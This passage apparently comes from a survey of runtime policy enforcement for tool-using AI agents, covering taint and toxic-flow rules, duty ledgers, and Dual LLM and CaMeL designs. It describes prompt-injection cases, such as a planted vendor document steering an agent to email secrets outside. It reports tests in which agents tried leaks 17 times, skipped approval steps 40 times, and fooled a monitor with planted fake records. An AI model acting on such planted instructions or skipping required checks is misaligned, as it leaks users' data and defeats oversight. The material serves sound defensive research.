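Rules that check earlier responses can also fail because of timing. InfoQ describes an agent with a $5,000 limit on transfers that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up responses, the engine allows all three, because no transfer has finished. If it adds up requests, the engine blocks the third. AWS says that it records a response shortly after a call completes, so a taint rule that checks responses might briefly miss a document that the agent has already received. This is why the example above refers to the request.

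AWS acknowledges that these rules involve tradeoffs. Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS says it built a separate language, and evaluation can take longer as the event log grows. The rules also depend on the quality of the log, so someone has to authenticate the events, ensure the timestamps are correct and keep each customer's history separate.

### Rules about influence

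FORGE stores each message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph instead of a list. It links an event to a later one if the first may have influenced the second. Whenever a model writes a message, FORGE links it to every message in the history that the application gave the model.

For a single agent with one continuous conversation, the graph is as coarse as a taint mark on the whole context, because everything earlier counts as an influence. With several agents, the graph is more precise than a list. Suppose one agent reads the vendor's document, and then another agent, which has received nothing from the first, emails a price list to a customer. If both write to the same log, a rule based only on order would block the email because it comes after the document. In the graph, no route leads from the document to the email, so FORGE allows it. If the first agent had sent the second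 a note about the document, the note would provide a route, and FORGE would count the email as tainted even though the second agent had never opened the document.

Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. The toxic-flow rule takes five lines:

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
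HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The next two lines define secrecy in the same way. The last line denies an action if it sends something to an outside recipient and is both tainted and secret.

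The second line is recursive, meaning it defines taint partly in terms of taint. Without recursion, an author would need separate rules for direct influence, influence through one intermediate event, influence through two, and so on without end. The engine starts from the known facts and applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. This always stops because the rules only add marks to existing events, and a run with *n* events can have at most 2*n* marks of taint and secrecy.

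Rules can also permit actions. When rules conflict, FORGE uses deny-overrides, which means the engine blocks an action if the rules derive `Deny`, even if they also derive `Allow`. If they derive only `Allow`, the action goes ahead, and if they derive neither, the operator's chosen default applies. A company that wants to let its lawyers receive confidential material therefore cannot just add an `Allow` rule for them. It has to narrow the prohibition, for instance by adding the condition `not Approved(a)` to the last line. Cedar and Dogwood also use deny-overrides, and they block any action that no rule permits.

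### The vendor example, event by event

In the vendor example, call the events v₁ to v₆, in the order of the six steps given earlier. FORGE receives three facts about them from outside the rules: v₃, the vendor's document, is untrusted input; v₅, the contents of the internal file, is sensitive input; and v₆, the email, is an external send. It also has the links between the events. The rules then add these marks:

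| Event | Tainted | Has secret | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁: the user's request | No | No | It depends on nothing untrusted or sensitive |
| v₂: the call to read the vendor's document | No | No | It depends only on what came before the document |
| v₃: the vendor's document | Yes | No | It is untrusted input |
| v₄: the call to read the internal file | Yes | No | The model had received v₃ |
| v₅: the internal file's contents | Yes | Yes | They are sensitive input, and they depend on v₄ |
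| v₆: the email | Yes | Yes | The model had received v₃ and v₅ |

The email is an external send with both marks, so the last rule derives `Deny(v₆)` and the engine blocks it. Although no attacker wrote the internal file, v₅ is tainted because it is the result of a call that an attacker may have influenced. The vendor's document may have led the agent to open that file rather than another.

The strict taint rule is shorter. It needs only the first two lines and

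```
Deny(a) :- Outbound(a), Tainted(a).
```

where `Outbound` covers every outbound action, including an email to the user. Changing one fact at a time shows where the two rules part, assuming that the engine allows whatever no rule denies:

| Change to the example | Strict taint rule | Toxic-flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocks v₆ | Blocks v₆ |
| The vendor's document counts as trusted | Allows v₆ | Allows v₆ |
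| The internal file is not sensitive | Blocks v₆ | Allows v₆ |
| The email goes to the user, not to an outsider | Blocks v₆ | Allows v₆ |
| The graph has no direct link from v₃ to v₆ | Blocks v₆ | Blocks v₆ |

The rules disagree in the third and fourth rows. In both, the strict rule stops an email that would reveal no secret to an outsider. But the third row also covers a confidential file that someone has wrongly labelled as public. That mistake defeats only the toxic-flow rule, because the strict rule doesn't use the label. Both rules make the same error in the second row, because each relies on someone having marked the vendor's document as untrusted.

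The last row shows recursion. Even without the direct link, the engine follows the dependencies from v₆ through v₅ and v₄ to v₃.

### How the languages compare

The languages differ mainly in how much of an agent's history a rule can use:

| What a rule can use | Languages | How it can express the strict taint rule |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed call | Cedar, Rego, Progent | Other software must supply a taint mark with each call |
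| The order of past events | Invariant Guardrails, AgentSpec, Dogwood | The rule looks for untrusted data earlier in the run |
| The graph of possible influence | FORGE | The rule follows links from untrusted data to the call |

Except for Cedar and Dogwood, these placements follow Palumbo and colleagues, who designed FORGE. They compared seven systems on five features, and only FORGE has all five. Support for time-based rules was not one of the features, and including it would have counted against FORGE. Dogwood can require that an approval is less than an hour old or limit spending within five minutes. FORGE has no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes such a rule has to handle the timestamps. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding temporal operators in future, based on the same logic that Dogwood already uses.

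The graph can also enforce rules that don't involve taint. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor and blocked it from publishing code until security scans had passed. Their rule requires every recent edit to have a passing scan that depends on it, so a scan that the agent ran before its last edit doesn't count. A rule that checked only the order of events would accept that scan. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a database query with a security flaw, and FORGE blocked publication. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and repaired the query before publishing.

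### How FORGE reaches a verdict

FORGE attaches itself to the places in an agent's software that call models, run tools or make web requests. When the agent proposes an action, the reference monitor holds it and does the following:

1. It finds the message in which the model asked for the action.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event that may have influenced that message.
3. It collects facts about the action, such as the tool and its arguments.
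4. It adds the identity and roles of the person or program on whose behalf the agent is acting.
5. It adds the relevant part of the event graph.
6. The policy engine applies the rules to all these facts.
7. The monitor blocks the action, releases it or applies the default, according to the verdict.

If the monitor blocks the action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try something else. For the toxic-flow rule, the explanation is that the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data and should not go to an outside address.

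The wait in step 2 matters because Datalog treats any fact that it cannot derive as false. Suppose the engine evaluated the email before it had received v₃. It could not derive that v₆ was tainted, so it would not derive `Deny`, and under a default of allowing actions, the email would go out. A rule that demands approval behaves in the opposite way. Palumbo and colleagues give the example

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
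```

which blocks a call to a protected service unless the engine can find an approval. Here a missing fact leads to an unnecessary refusal. Missing information therefore makes a taint prohibition too lenient and an approval requirement too strict, and for the taint rules in particular, the record has to be complete before the engine decides.

In step 4, the policy engine checks the credentials itself, so an agent cannot acquire a role by claiming to have it.

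Palumbo and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that an action the policy denies will never take effect, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that no relevant action bypasses the monitor. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, their links, the proposed action and the identities involved. Extra links in the graph are safe for a prohibition because they can only make it stricter, but missing links are unsafe. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that FORGE does not intercept, such as an agent's code writing directly to a network connection.

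If the two conditions hold, the guarantee follows almost immediately, because the monitor releases nothing that the engine has denied. Meeting those conditions is the hard part. The guarantee covers only what the policy states, whether a person wrote the rules or a language model translated them from ordinary prose.

An author can also weaken the guarantee by letting a rule consult a model. Enforcement stays outside the agent, but the verdict again depends on how a model reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Palumbo and colleagues test such a rule with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that deals with different people on one user's behalf. When a manager asks whether the user is free this week, the rule has a language model check the draft reply for private reasons. FORGE rejects a draft that mentions doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch, then allows a second draft that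 gives only the free times. A taint label could not have distinguished the two drafts. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model may miss a cleverly worded disclosure, and they leave its error rate under attack as an open problem.

### Tests of enforcement

To compare enforcement with a prompt, Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. The user asked it to summarize an outside company's document, which contained planted text presenting the sending of top-secret merger plans to an outside address as officially authorized. In one arrangement, the agent had only a written instruction not to leak confidential data. In the others, FORGE enforced either the toxic-flow rule or an older military-style scheme that bars an agent from reading files above its clearance or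 writing to anyone with a lower clearance. The researchers ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs with a leak | External emails blocked | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 5 of 5 | None | 5.3 seconds |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 9 | 7.9 seconds |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for secret | 0 of 5 | 2 | 7.6 seconds |
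| Toxic-flow rule | 0 of 5 | 6 | 11.1 seconds |

With only five runs, a defence that let through 45% of attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of showing no leaks (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). All the runs also used the same attack and the same small model, so the five leaks are poor evidence of how often a written instruction would fail with a current model, which would probably resist this attack much better.

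The blocked emails are more informative. The model accepted the false authority and tried to email an outsider 17 times in all, and FORGE blocked every attempt. There is reason to expect the same result in the next run, because the rules don't depend on the document's wording.

The agent also completed a legitimate task, summarising an internal report and emailing it to a colleague, in all five runs under every arrangement. The toxic-flow rule could not have blocked this task, because it involved no untrusted text and no outside recipient. On AgentDojo, a much larger benchmark, FORGE's rules did stop a good deal of legitimate work.

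Another test, which had no attacker, used MALADE, a research system in which several agents use US Food and Drug Administration drug labels to study whether a type of drug is associated with a health problem. The policy required an agent to get a supervisor's approval in each session before it queried the labels. Agents given only written instructions made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, no unauthorised query went through. It blocked 40, and after each refusal the agent could register for approval and try again. The system reached the right answer in all 15 runs both with and without enforcement, but with enforcement the mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

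This is good evidence that agents skip procedural steps even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and that a clear refusal can get them to comply. But the fifteen runs covered only three questions and used GPT-4.1, and newer models may follow such instructions more often.

With 32 agents running at once on a simulated airline's customer service tasks, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds to reach a decision, or 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side. When Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, the monitor handled about 24,000 decisions a second. Agents slow down mainly because refusals lead to more model calls, each of which can take seconds. The published figures don't show how FORGE would perform in very long sessions. The event graph grows throughout a session, and Palumbo and colleagues leave to future work a method that would update earlier results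 instead of recalculating them.

### Enforcement in released products

AWS sells external enforcement as a service to companies that build agents. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March 2026. A customer routes its agent's tool calls through a gateway, which checks each call against the policies before the tool runs. Security staff can change the policies without touching the agent's code. Once the customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits, so a tool added later can't be used until someone writes a rule for it. This default would have prevented the calendar mistake described earlier, as long as calendar calls went through the gateway.

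AgentCore Policy at first supported only Cedar, so a company that wanted a taint rule had to track the taint itself. It now also supports Dogwood, with a limit of 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy. A company can first run a temporal policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, to find out how much legitimate work the policy would block. According to InfoQ, the interpreter that AWS released with the open-source language is only for trying it out. AWS has since introduced a Dogwood engine that runs locally and a sandbox for agents that uses the language.

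Mozilla has built taint tracking into a consumer product, the Firefox assistant Smart Window, which can read web pages and remember things about the user. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* says that the browser labels a conversation's state when the assistant deals with untrusted content or private data. In Firefox's source code, each conversation has two flags, `untrustedInput` and `privateData`, which are the two bits the toxic-flow rule requires.

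Once either flag is on, later tool calls cannot turn it off. Firefox saves both flags with the conversation, so closing the browser doesn't clear them. If the assistant requests several tool calls at once, changes to the flags take effect only after the whole batch has finished. This is reasonable because the model chose all the calls before receiving any results, so a web page returned by one call cannot have influenced another in the same batch.

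The flags still have gaps. Conversations from before Mozilla began saving the flags resume with both off, even if they contain untrusted text. Reading the user's stored memories turns on the private-data flag but not the untrusted-input flag, as one of Mozilla's tests confirms. If an attacker got an instruction into a memory, reading it would not mark the conversation as untrusted.

Mozilla's developers had planned a more ambitious design. *Security layer*, a ticket in the company's public bug tracker, proposed tagging all input, defining how taint spreads through a model's output and classifying actions by sensitivity. Firefox would then have responded to a risky action by filtering web addresses, shortening the conversation or asking the user's permission. Mozilla closed the ticket as something it would not fix. According to the closing comment, the team had already built the flags and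 their enforcement, and could specify a more elegant design later if it wanted one.

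## The case for a full language of duties and exemptions

FORGE and Cedar decide whether an agent may take an action, but an organisation's own rules usually cover more. A bank may let an agent make a large payment only if somebody reports it afterwards, waive the report for payments to certain customers, and let its treasury lift a general ban. Joshi and colleagues argue that the software governing agents should be able to represent all these rules. Their prototype, AgenticRei, supports permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, and lets the person writing the rules state which one prevails when two conflict.

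Joshi and colleagues base part of their argument on accountability. They describe a failure called authority creep, in which a company introduces an agent as a cautious assistant and then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements until the agent acts alone, though nobody decided that it should. In April 2026, US banking regulators issued guidance on model risk that left out agentic AI but still held each bank responsible for governing it. Joshi and colleagues want limits and exemptions to be explicit rules, so that changing one is a decision for which a named person is responsible.

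### Earlier languages for duties

AgenticRei gets its four kinds of rule from Rei, a language that three of the same researchers, Kagal, Finin and Joshi, published in 2003 in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*. They designed it for buildings where phones and laptops find and use nearby services such as printers. In their example of a dispensation, a man no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries. Rei also lets an author write rules about other rules, stating that federal policy overrides state policy or that one named rule overrides another.

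Rei did not make anyone perform a duty. Its policy engine only worked out, from reports of events, which duties were still open. The person or program with a duty could compare the effects of performing and ignoring it, then decide whether to perform it. Kagal and colleagues tested Rei in a security system called Vigil, but Vigil used only the parts of the language that deal with roles, access and delegation, so the test did not cover duties.

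An older language, Ponder, ties obligations to events. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) gives an example in which three failed logins in a row oblige the security administrator, a person or a program, to disable the account and log the event. Ponder also has "refrain" rules, which the actor has to enforce on itself. For example, test engineers must not disclose results while a test is running. The people who would receive the results have no reason to refuse them, so a check at their end would not help. A rule in an agent's system prompt has the same weakness as a refrain rule, because it relies on the agent to enforce it on itself.

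XACML, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, gives obligations to the enforcement point, the component that carries out the policy engine's decision. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), a discussion on the standard's mailing list, points out that the engine cannot know whether the enforcement point complied. But according to a passage quoted on the same list, the standard requires a conforming enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can discharge every obligation. Joshi and colleagues' abstract counts XACML among the systems that cover only permissions and prohibitions. In the body of the paper, they more accurately acknowledge XACML's obligations but object that nothing follows them through to completion.

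### How AgenticRei reaches a verdict

AgenticRei intercepts tool calls and messages to other agents, and handles each one in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A program turns the proposed action into a statement of who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. It also collects any credentials that came with the request and discards those from issuers the policy does not trust.
2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine applies the rules and returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, along with any duties that come with a permission.
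3. **Apply.** The software runs the action or blocks it. If it runs the action, it adds the text of any duties to the tool's result. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation.

PROHIBIT means a rule forbids the action. DEFAULT-DENY means that no rule permits it, or that something went wrong, such as a timeout. The agent can't act in either case, but the difference helps whoever reads the log, because a DEFAULT-DENY may reveal a gap in the rules. The log also records a fingerprint of the rule set, so an auditor can tell which version allowed a disputed payment.

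The rules stay the same between requests, so the engine can work out most of their consequences in advance. In preliminary measurements on one machine, Joshi and colleagues found that a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including looking up any duties. By comparison, a model may take seconds to choose its next step.

An agent acquires a duty through a *provision*, which links a permission to an obligation. When the engine permits the action, a separate obligation manager records the duty and its deadline before the agent receives the tool's result. If the duty is still open when the deadline passes, the manager raises an alert.

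AgenticRei also handles conflicts between rules differently from FORGE and Cedar, where an exception has to go into the prohibition itself. In AgenticRei, a policy writer can leave the prohibition unchanged, write a separate permission and state that the permission outranks it. This suits organisations in which one department sets a general ban and another handles the exceptions, but it also lets anyone who can add a priority cancel a prohibition. Joshi and colleagues want a junior authority to be able to extend a senior authority's rules without overriding them, but have not yet worked out a formal method for this.

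Rules can refer to classes of things as well as individual items. A hospital might prohibit agents from reading protected health information and list treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of it. The engine then applies the prohibition to both, and to any kind added later, without anyone editing the rule. Someone still has to classify each new kind of record. Until then, only the default denial protects that record, and it does not apply if a broader permission covers the record.

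### A payment, an approval and a report

Joshi and colleagues' payments example uses all of these features. In simplified notation, the policy is:

```
prohibit P1: the payments agent makes a high-value payment
permit   P2: the payments agent makes a payment,
             if it presents an approval issued by the treasury authority
             (provision: D1)
duty     D1: the payments agent reports the payment to the
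             financial authorities within 15 days
waive    W1: duty D1, if the other party is legally exempt

P2 outranks P1
W1 outranks D1
Anything not permitted is denied
```

These rules give the following results:

| Payment | Verdict | Must the agent report it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-value, no approval | PROHIBIT | No payment to report |
| High-value, approval from an untrusted issuer | PROHIBIT | No payment to report |
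| High-value, treasury approval | PERMIT | Yes |
| High-value, treasury approval, exempt recipient | PERMIT | No, W1 waives the duty |
| Ordinary, no approval | DEFAULT-DENY | No payment to report |

A bank probably would not want the result in the last row. The example contains no permission for ordinary payments, so a working policy would need another rule.

The example also has weaknesses that matter if an attacker can influence the agent. P2 checks who issued the approval, but not which payment it was for. If an agent can present the same approval twice, an approval to pay a real supplier would also cover a false invoice. P2 could prevent this by requiring the approval to name the recipient and the amount.

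A second problem is that the rules mention high-value payments without giving a figure. The extraction program decides which payments count as high-value, so a developer could raise the threshold there without changing any rule. The policy was supposed to prevent this kind of unnoticed change. Putting the figure in the rules would solve the problem.

The approvals are still simulated. The prototype checks the issuer's name against a list of trusted issuers but does not check a cryptographic signature, so it could not detect a forged approval that used a trusted issuer's name. Joshi and colleagues say they are working on real verification and on connecting AgenticRei to production agent software.

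### Adding taint to the request

None of the published examples deals with taint, and the rule base does not store what an agent has read. The remedy is the same as for Cedar, which is to have other software keep the history and supply it with each request. The following is an illustration of how that could work and does not come from the paper. It shows the facts for step 6 of the vendor example, in which the agent tries to email an outsider, and then the two rules:

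```
Facts supplied with the request
    action:   SendEmail, to an outside recipient
    context:  Tainted, HoldsSecret

Classes
    SendEmail, UploadFile, MakePayment and CreateMeeting
    are kinds of OutboundAction

Strict taint rule
    prohibit any agent: OutboundAction, if context is Tainted

Toxic-flow rule
    prohibit any agent: OutboundAction to an outside recipient,
    if context is Tainted and HoldsSecret
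```

A small tracking program would set the two context marks, and both rules would then return PROHIBIT for this email. The classes would also help with the earlier example in which a developer forgot to check the calendar tool. Once somebody lists `CreateMeeting` as a kind of outbound action, every rule about outbound actions covers it.

If the tracking program failed to supply the `Tainted` mark, neither prohibition would apply. Because AgenticRei denies by default, an author could instead write the strict rule as a permission that allows outbound actions only if the context carries a `Clean` mark. A missing mark would then block the action.

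Duties can conflict with taint rules. Suppose the payments agent reads a supplier's invoice, which taints its context, and the policy author has let treasury approvals override the strict taint rule so that the agent can still pay. Once it pays, it has 15 days to report the payment, but filing the report is also an outbound action, so the taint rule forbids it. In Rei, an obligation to act does not include permission to act, so the policy author has to add a permission for the report and rank it above the prohibition, or have a program that has not read the invoice file the report. A system that only allowed or denied actions would also block the report, and would keep no record that it was due.

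Joshi and colleagues did not test AgenticRei on an attack benchmark. They argue that benchmarks such as AgentDojo measure how well a model resists manipulation, whereas AgenticRei limits what a manipulated model can do. But a benchmark can also show how many attacks use actions the rules permit, and how much legitimate work the rules block. Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo in this way for FORGE, but there are no comparable figures for AgenticRei.

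### Which duties software can enforce

A monitor can stop an agent from doing something, but making it do something is harder. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt it. He described such monitors as *security automata*, which change state as the program runs and stop it if it attempts a step that the current state does not allow.

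For the strict taint rule, the machine's two states are the two values of the taint bit described earlier. The machine halts the program only if the program attempts an outbound action while the machine is in the tainted state.

Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. A program that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and the monitor can halt it there. "The agent must eventually report the payment" is not a safety property, because the agent might still send the report however long it has waited. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and halting the agent would only guarantee that the report never arrives. A deadline lets the monitor detect the failure, but the monitor still can't produce the report.

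In *Edit Automata* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress a step and let the program continue, or insert steps of their own. FORGE suppresses a step when it refuses a call and lets the agent try something else. A monitor that can insert steps could carry out some duties itself, such as sending a standard notice to the head of security. It would need a person or another model for duties that call for judgment, such as explaining why a payment was necessary.

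AgenticRei always records a duty when it permits the action, whatever the agent does, but it then only gives the agent the text of the duty and waits for the agent to perform it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it with how organisations supervise people through deadlines and audits. They plan to store signed receipts as proof that an agent has met its duties. This may be good enough for a report due in 15 days, since somebody can follow up if it is late, but it is much less useful for a duty meant to prevent an attack.

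### Three ways to write the routing rule

The routing rule is a duty of that kind, and an author could write it in three ways. In the vendor example, they differ in what happens when the document arrives at step 3:

| Form of the rule | What the monitor does with the document | What happens if the agent does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to perform later | Gives it to the agent, with a note that the quarantined model must process it | The planning model has already read the planted instruction |
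| A precondition | Withholds it until the quarantined model has processed it | The planning model never receives it |
| A step that the monitor performs | Sends it to the quarantined model and gives the agent only the output | The agent has no part in the decision |

The duty to perform later offers little protection. By the time it applies, the planted instruction is in the planning model's context. AgenticRei would also add the text of the duty to the same tool result that contains the vendor's document, so the model would receive the organisation's and the attacker's instructions together. The obligation manager might report a missed deadline, but the agent could already have sent the email by then.

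A precondition is a prohibition with an exception, and even a simple monitor can enforce it. In the style of FORGE's rules, it might be:

```
Deny(d) :- DeliverToPlanner(d), Untrusted(d), not Quarantined(d).
```

Here `d` is the delivery of a document to the planning model, so the monitor has to control what the model receives as well as what it requests. A monitor that checked only tool calls could refuse the call to read the file, but it could not withhold the contents once the tool had returned them.

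If the monitor performs the step, the agent does not have to request the processing or recover from a refusal. But the monitor must then specify what the quarantined model should return, such as a summary or an invoice number. Anderson's panel wanted a reference monitor that could be analysed completely, and adding this step makes the monitor a larger program that is harder to analyse that way.

### What ordinary policy engines can express

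Joshi and colleagues claim that production engines cannot express much of this, though the strength of the claim varies. In one version of their abstract, they say such engines ["mostly cannot"](Joshi and colleagues) express the constraints in their examples.

 In another version, Joshi and colleagues leave out the word "mostly".

Some of the examples are easy to rewrite. FORGE's language could express the payment ban and its exception in one line:

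```
Deny(p) :- HighValue(p), not TreasuryApproval(p).
```

For high-value payments, this blocks the same cases as P1 and P2 combined with the priority between them. A recursive rule like the one FORGE uses for taint could also handle classes within classes. AgenticRei adds a clearer separation here between a ban and its exceptions, which matters more as the number of rule authors grows.

Preconditions are also within reach of other languages. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote rules in a temporal logic, which can refer to earlier events and to the time that has passed since. They call their rules obligations, but each one is a precondition. The rule on destructive actions, for example, is

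□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)).

This means that at every point in a run (□), a destructive action on any *a* requires that *a* was approved at some earlier point (⧫).

The researchers replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitoring program. Five general rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 29.3% of the runs with no attack. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, as a list of tool names would have done. These figures are therefore weak evidence about the value of checking for approvals.

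A more specific rule used the history to flag a bank transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all transfers, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, though there were only 25 such runs. It also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70%.

The rule was also easy to mislead. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like an account record, 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged now passed as safe. They then changed the rule to accept only data returned by a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines got past this version, and it detected as many attacks as before. Approvals need the same protection, because a precondition is useless if an attacker can fake the evidence that it was met. Since the study used recordings, it can't show what an agent would have done after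 a refusal.

Deadlines are harder for an ordinary engine, but an author can enforce some of them indirectly. This illustrative rule blocks a new high-value payment while the report on an earlier one is overdue:

```
Deny(new) :- HighValue(new), ReportRequired(old),
             DaysSince(old) > 15, not Reported(old).
```

The agent then has to file the report before it can make another large payment. Dogwood's 24-hour window is too short for this, and in FORGE whoever writes the rule would have to handle the timestamps. The rule also has no effect if the agent never attempts another large payment. To detect a missed deadline when nothing else happens, a system needs a timer and a list of open duties, which AgenticRei's obligation manager provides.

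If the rule's author knows about a waiver in advance, it can be a condition in the rule, such as `not Exempt(old)`. But if an official excuses a particular report a week after the payment, the system needs a record of that reporting duty to mark as waived. An engine that only returns verdicts on proposed actions keeps no such record.

### A ledger of duties

One system, *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does keep a record of this kind and uses it to control the agent. It treats the steps of a user's task as obligations. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the request into a contract that states what the agent may do, what it must do, where important values such as the recipient may come from, and what counts as finished. Ordinary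 software then checks that the contract is consistent.

A ledger gives each obligation one of four states:

- PENDING, if it has to wait for an earlier step.
- ACTIVE, if the agent can work on it now.
- VERIFIED, if there is evidence that the agent has met it.
- WAIVED, if an exemption in the contract applies.

The obligation to send the report stays PENDING until the agent looks up the owner. It then becomes ACTIVE, and the agent may send the report, but only to the recipient that the lookup supports. TraceGrant checks the email tool's actual result before it marks the obligation as VERIFIED. When the agent says it has finished, the system accepts the claim only if every required obligation is VERIFIED or WAIVED.

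This gets around part of Schneider's limit. TraceGrant can't force the agent to send the report, but it can reject any claim that the task is complete until the agent has sent it. "Never accept an unfinished task" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. In tests with deliberately introduced failures, the full system accepted no false claims of success, while the system without the final check accepted all of them.

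With TraceGrant, none of the 949 attack cases in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 9.64% without a defence. Under attack, the agent completed 77.32% of its tasks with TraceGrant and 73.10% without a defence. When there was no attack, TraceGrant reduced task completion from 85.28% to 80.71%.

The ledger may have done little to stop these attacks. Their success rate stayed at zero when Liao and colleagues removed the contract, and again when they removed the checks on completion. It rose only to 0.76% when they removed the checks on each action. In a more direct test, they bypassed the model and submitted 82 unauthorised actions to the monitor. The full system rejected all of them, while the version without checks on each action rejected 11.4%.

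The contracts were fairly accurate. Liao and colleagues compared 97 of them with human-written contracts and found five that were too strict and none that allowed too much. But a correct contract does not help if the workspace lists the wrong owner, because the guarantee holds only if the values in accepted records are genuine. The contract also comes from one user's request, so it would not include a bank's standing duty to report large payments unless somebody added it. TraceGrant is not designed to keep message contents confidential, which Liao and colleagues leave to separate controls on information flow.

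## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

By the time a taint rule blocks the email in the vendor example, the planning model has already read the planted instruction. The strict version of the rule also keeps the user from getting the summary. Some researchers therefore think blocking is too blunt to rely on alone. They would build the routing rule into the agent's design, so that the planning model never reads the vendor's document and can still use its tools.

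### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, assumed that language models would go on following planted instructions and asked what kind of assistant developers could safely build anyway. His design has three parts:

- A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. It corresponds to the planning model.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison expects that it may "go rogue at any moment".
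- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planning model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The planning model, which has seen neither the email nor its summary, writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`. The controller replaces that name with the summary before showing the reply to the user.

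The planning model can't be shown the summary either, because an instruction planted in the email can make the quarantined model repeat that instruction in its output. Willison allows the planning model to see the output only if the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller confirms that the answer is one of them.

Showing hidden text to the user also carries some risk. If the text contains an image, displaying it sends a web request that can include private data, so the controller has to restrict images and links. The text may also persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection.

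### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in March 2025, fixes a flaw in this pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then carries out its original steps with that address and sends the document to the attacker.

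In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. The program uses a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
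```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they function as labels. Because `address` comes from the notes, it is untrusted. A policy for `send_email` can require a trusted recipient. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the email without asking for approval. Otherwise, it prompts the user to approve the email.

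The tags can also help if the attacker changes `name` instead. Bob would then receive the wrong document at his real address, which a check on the recipient alone would not catch. A rule that Bob must be allowed to read `document` would catch it if the document were confidential.

An attacker who plants text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model has already written it. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing the program in advance also prevents the plan from depending on what the tools return. The program can test a value and take one of two branches, but the planning model cannot read the notes and then decide on steps it had not foreseen.

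The design can also improve privacy. Finding an address in a text is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the planning model then receives the user's request but not the notes.

CaMeL's designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests can tire users.

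### How FIDES keeps the context clean

FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planning model chooses one step at a time and can see the results of earlier steps if their labels permit it.

Every message, tool call and argument has a label. Labels come from the tools, which can label a whole result or each field separately. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so an email might have a trusted sender field but an untrusted subject and body.

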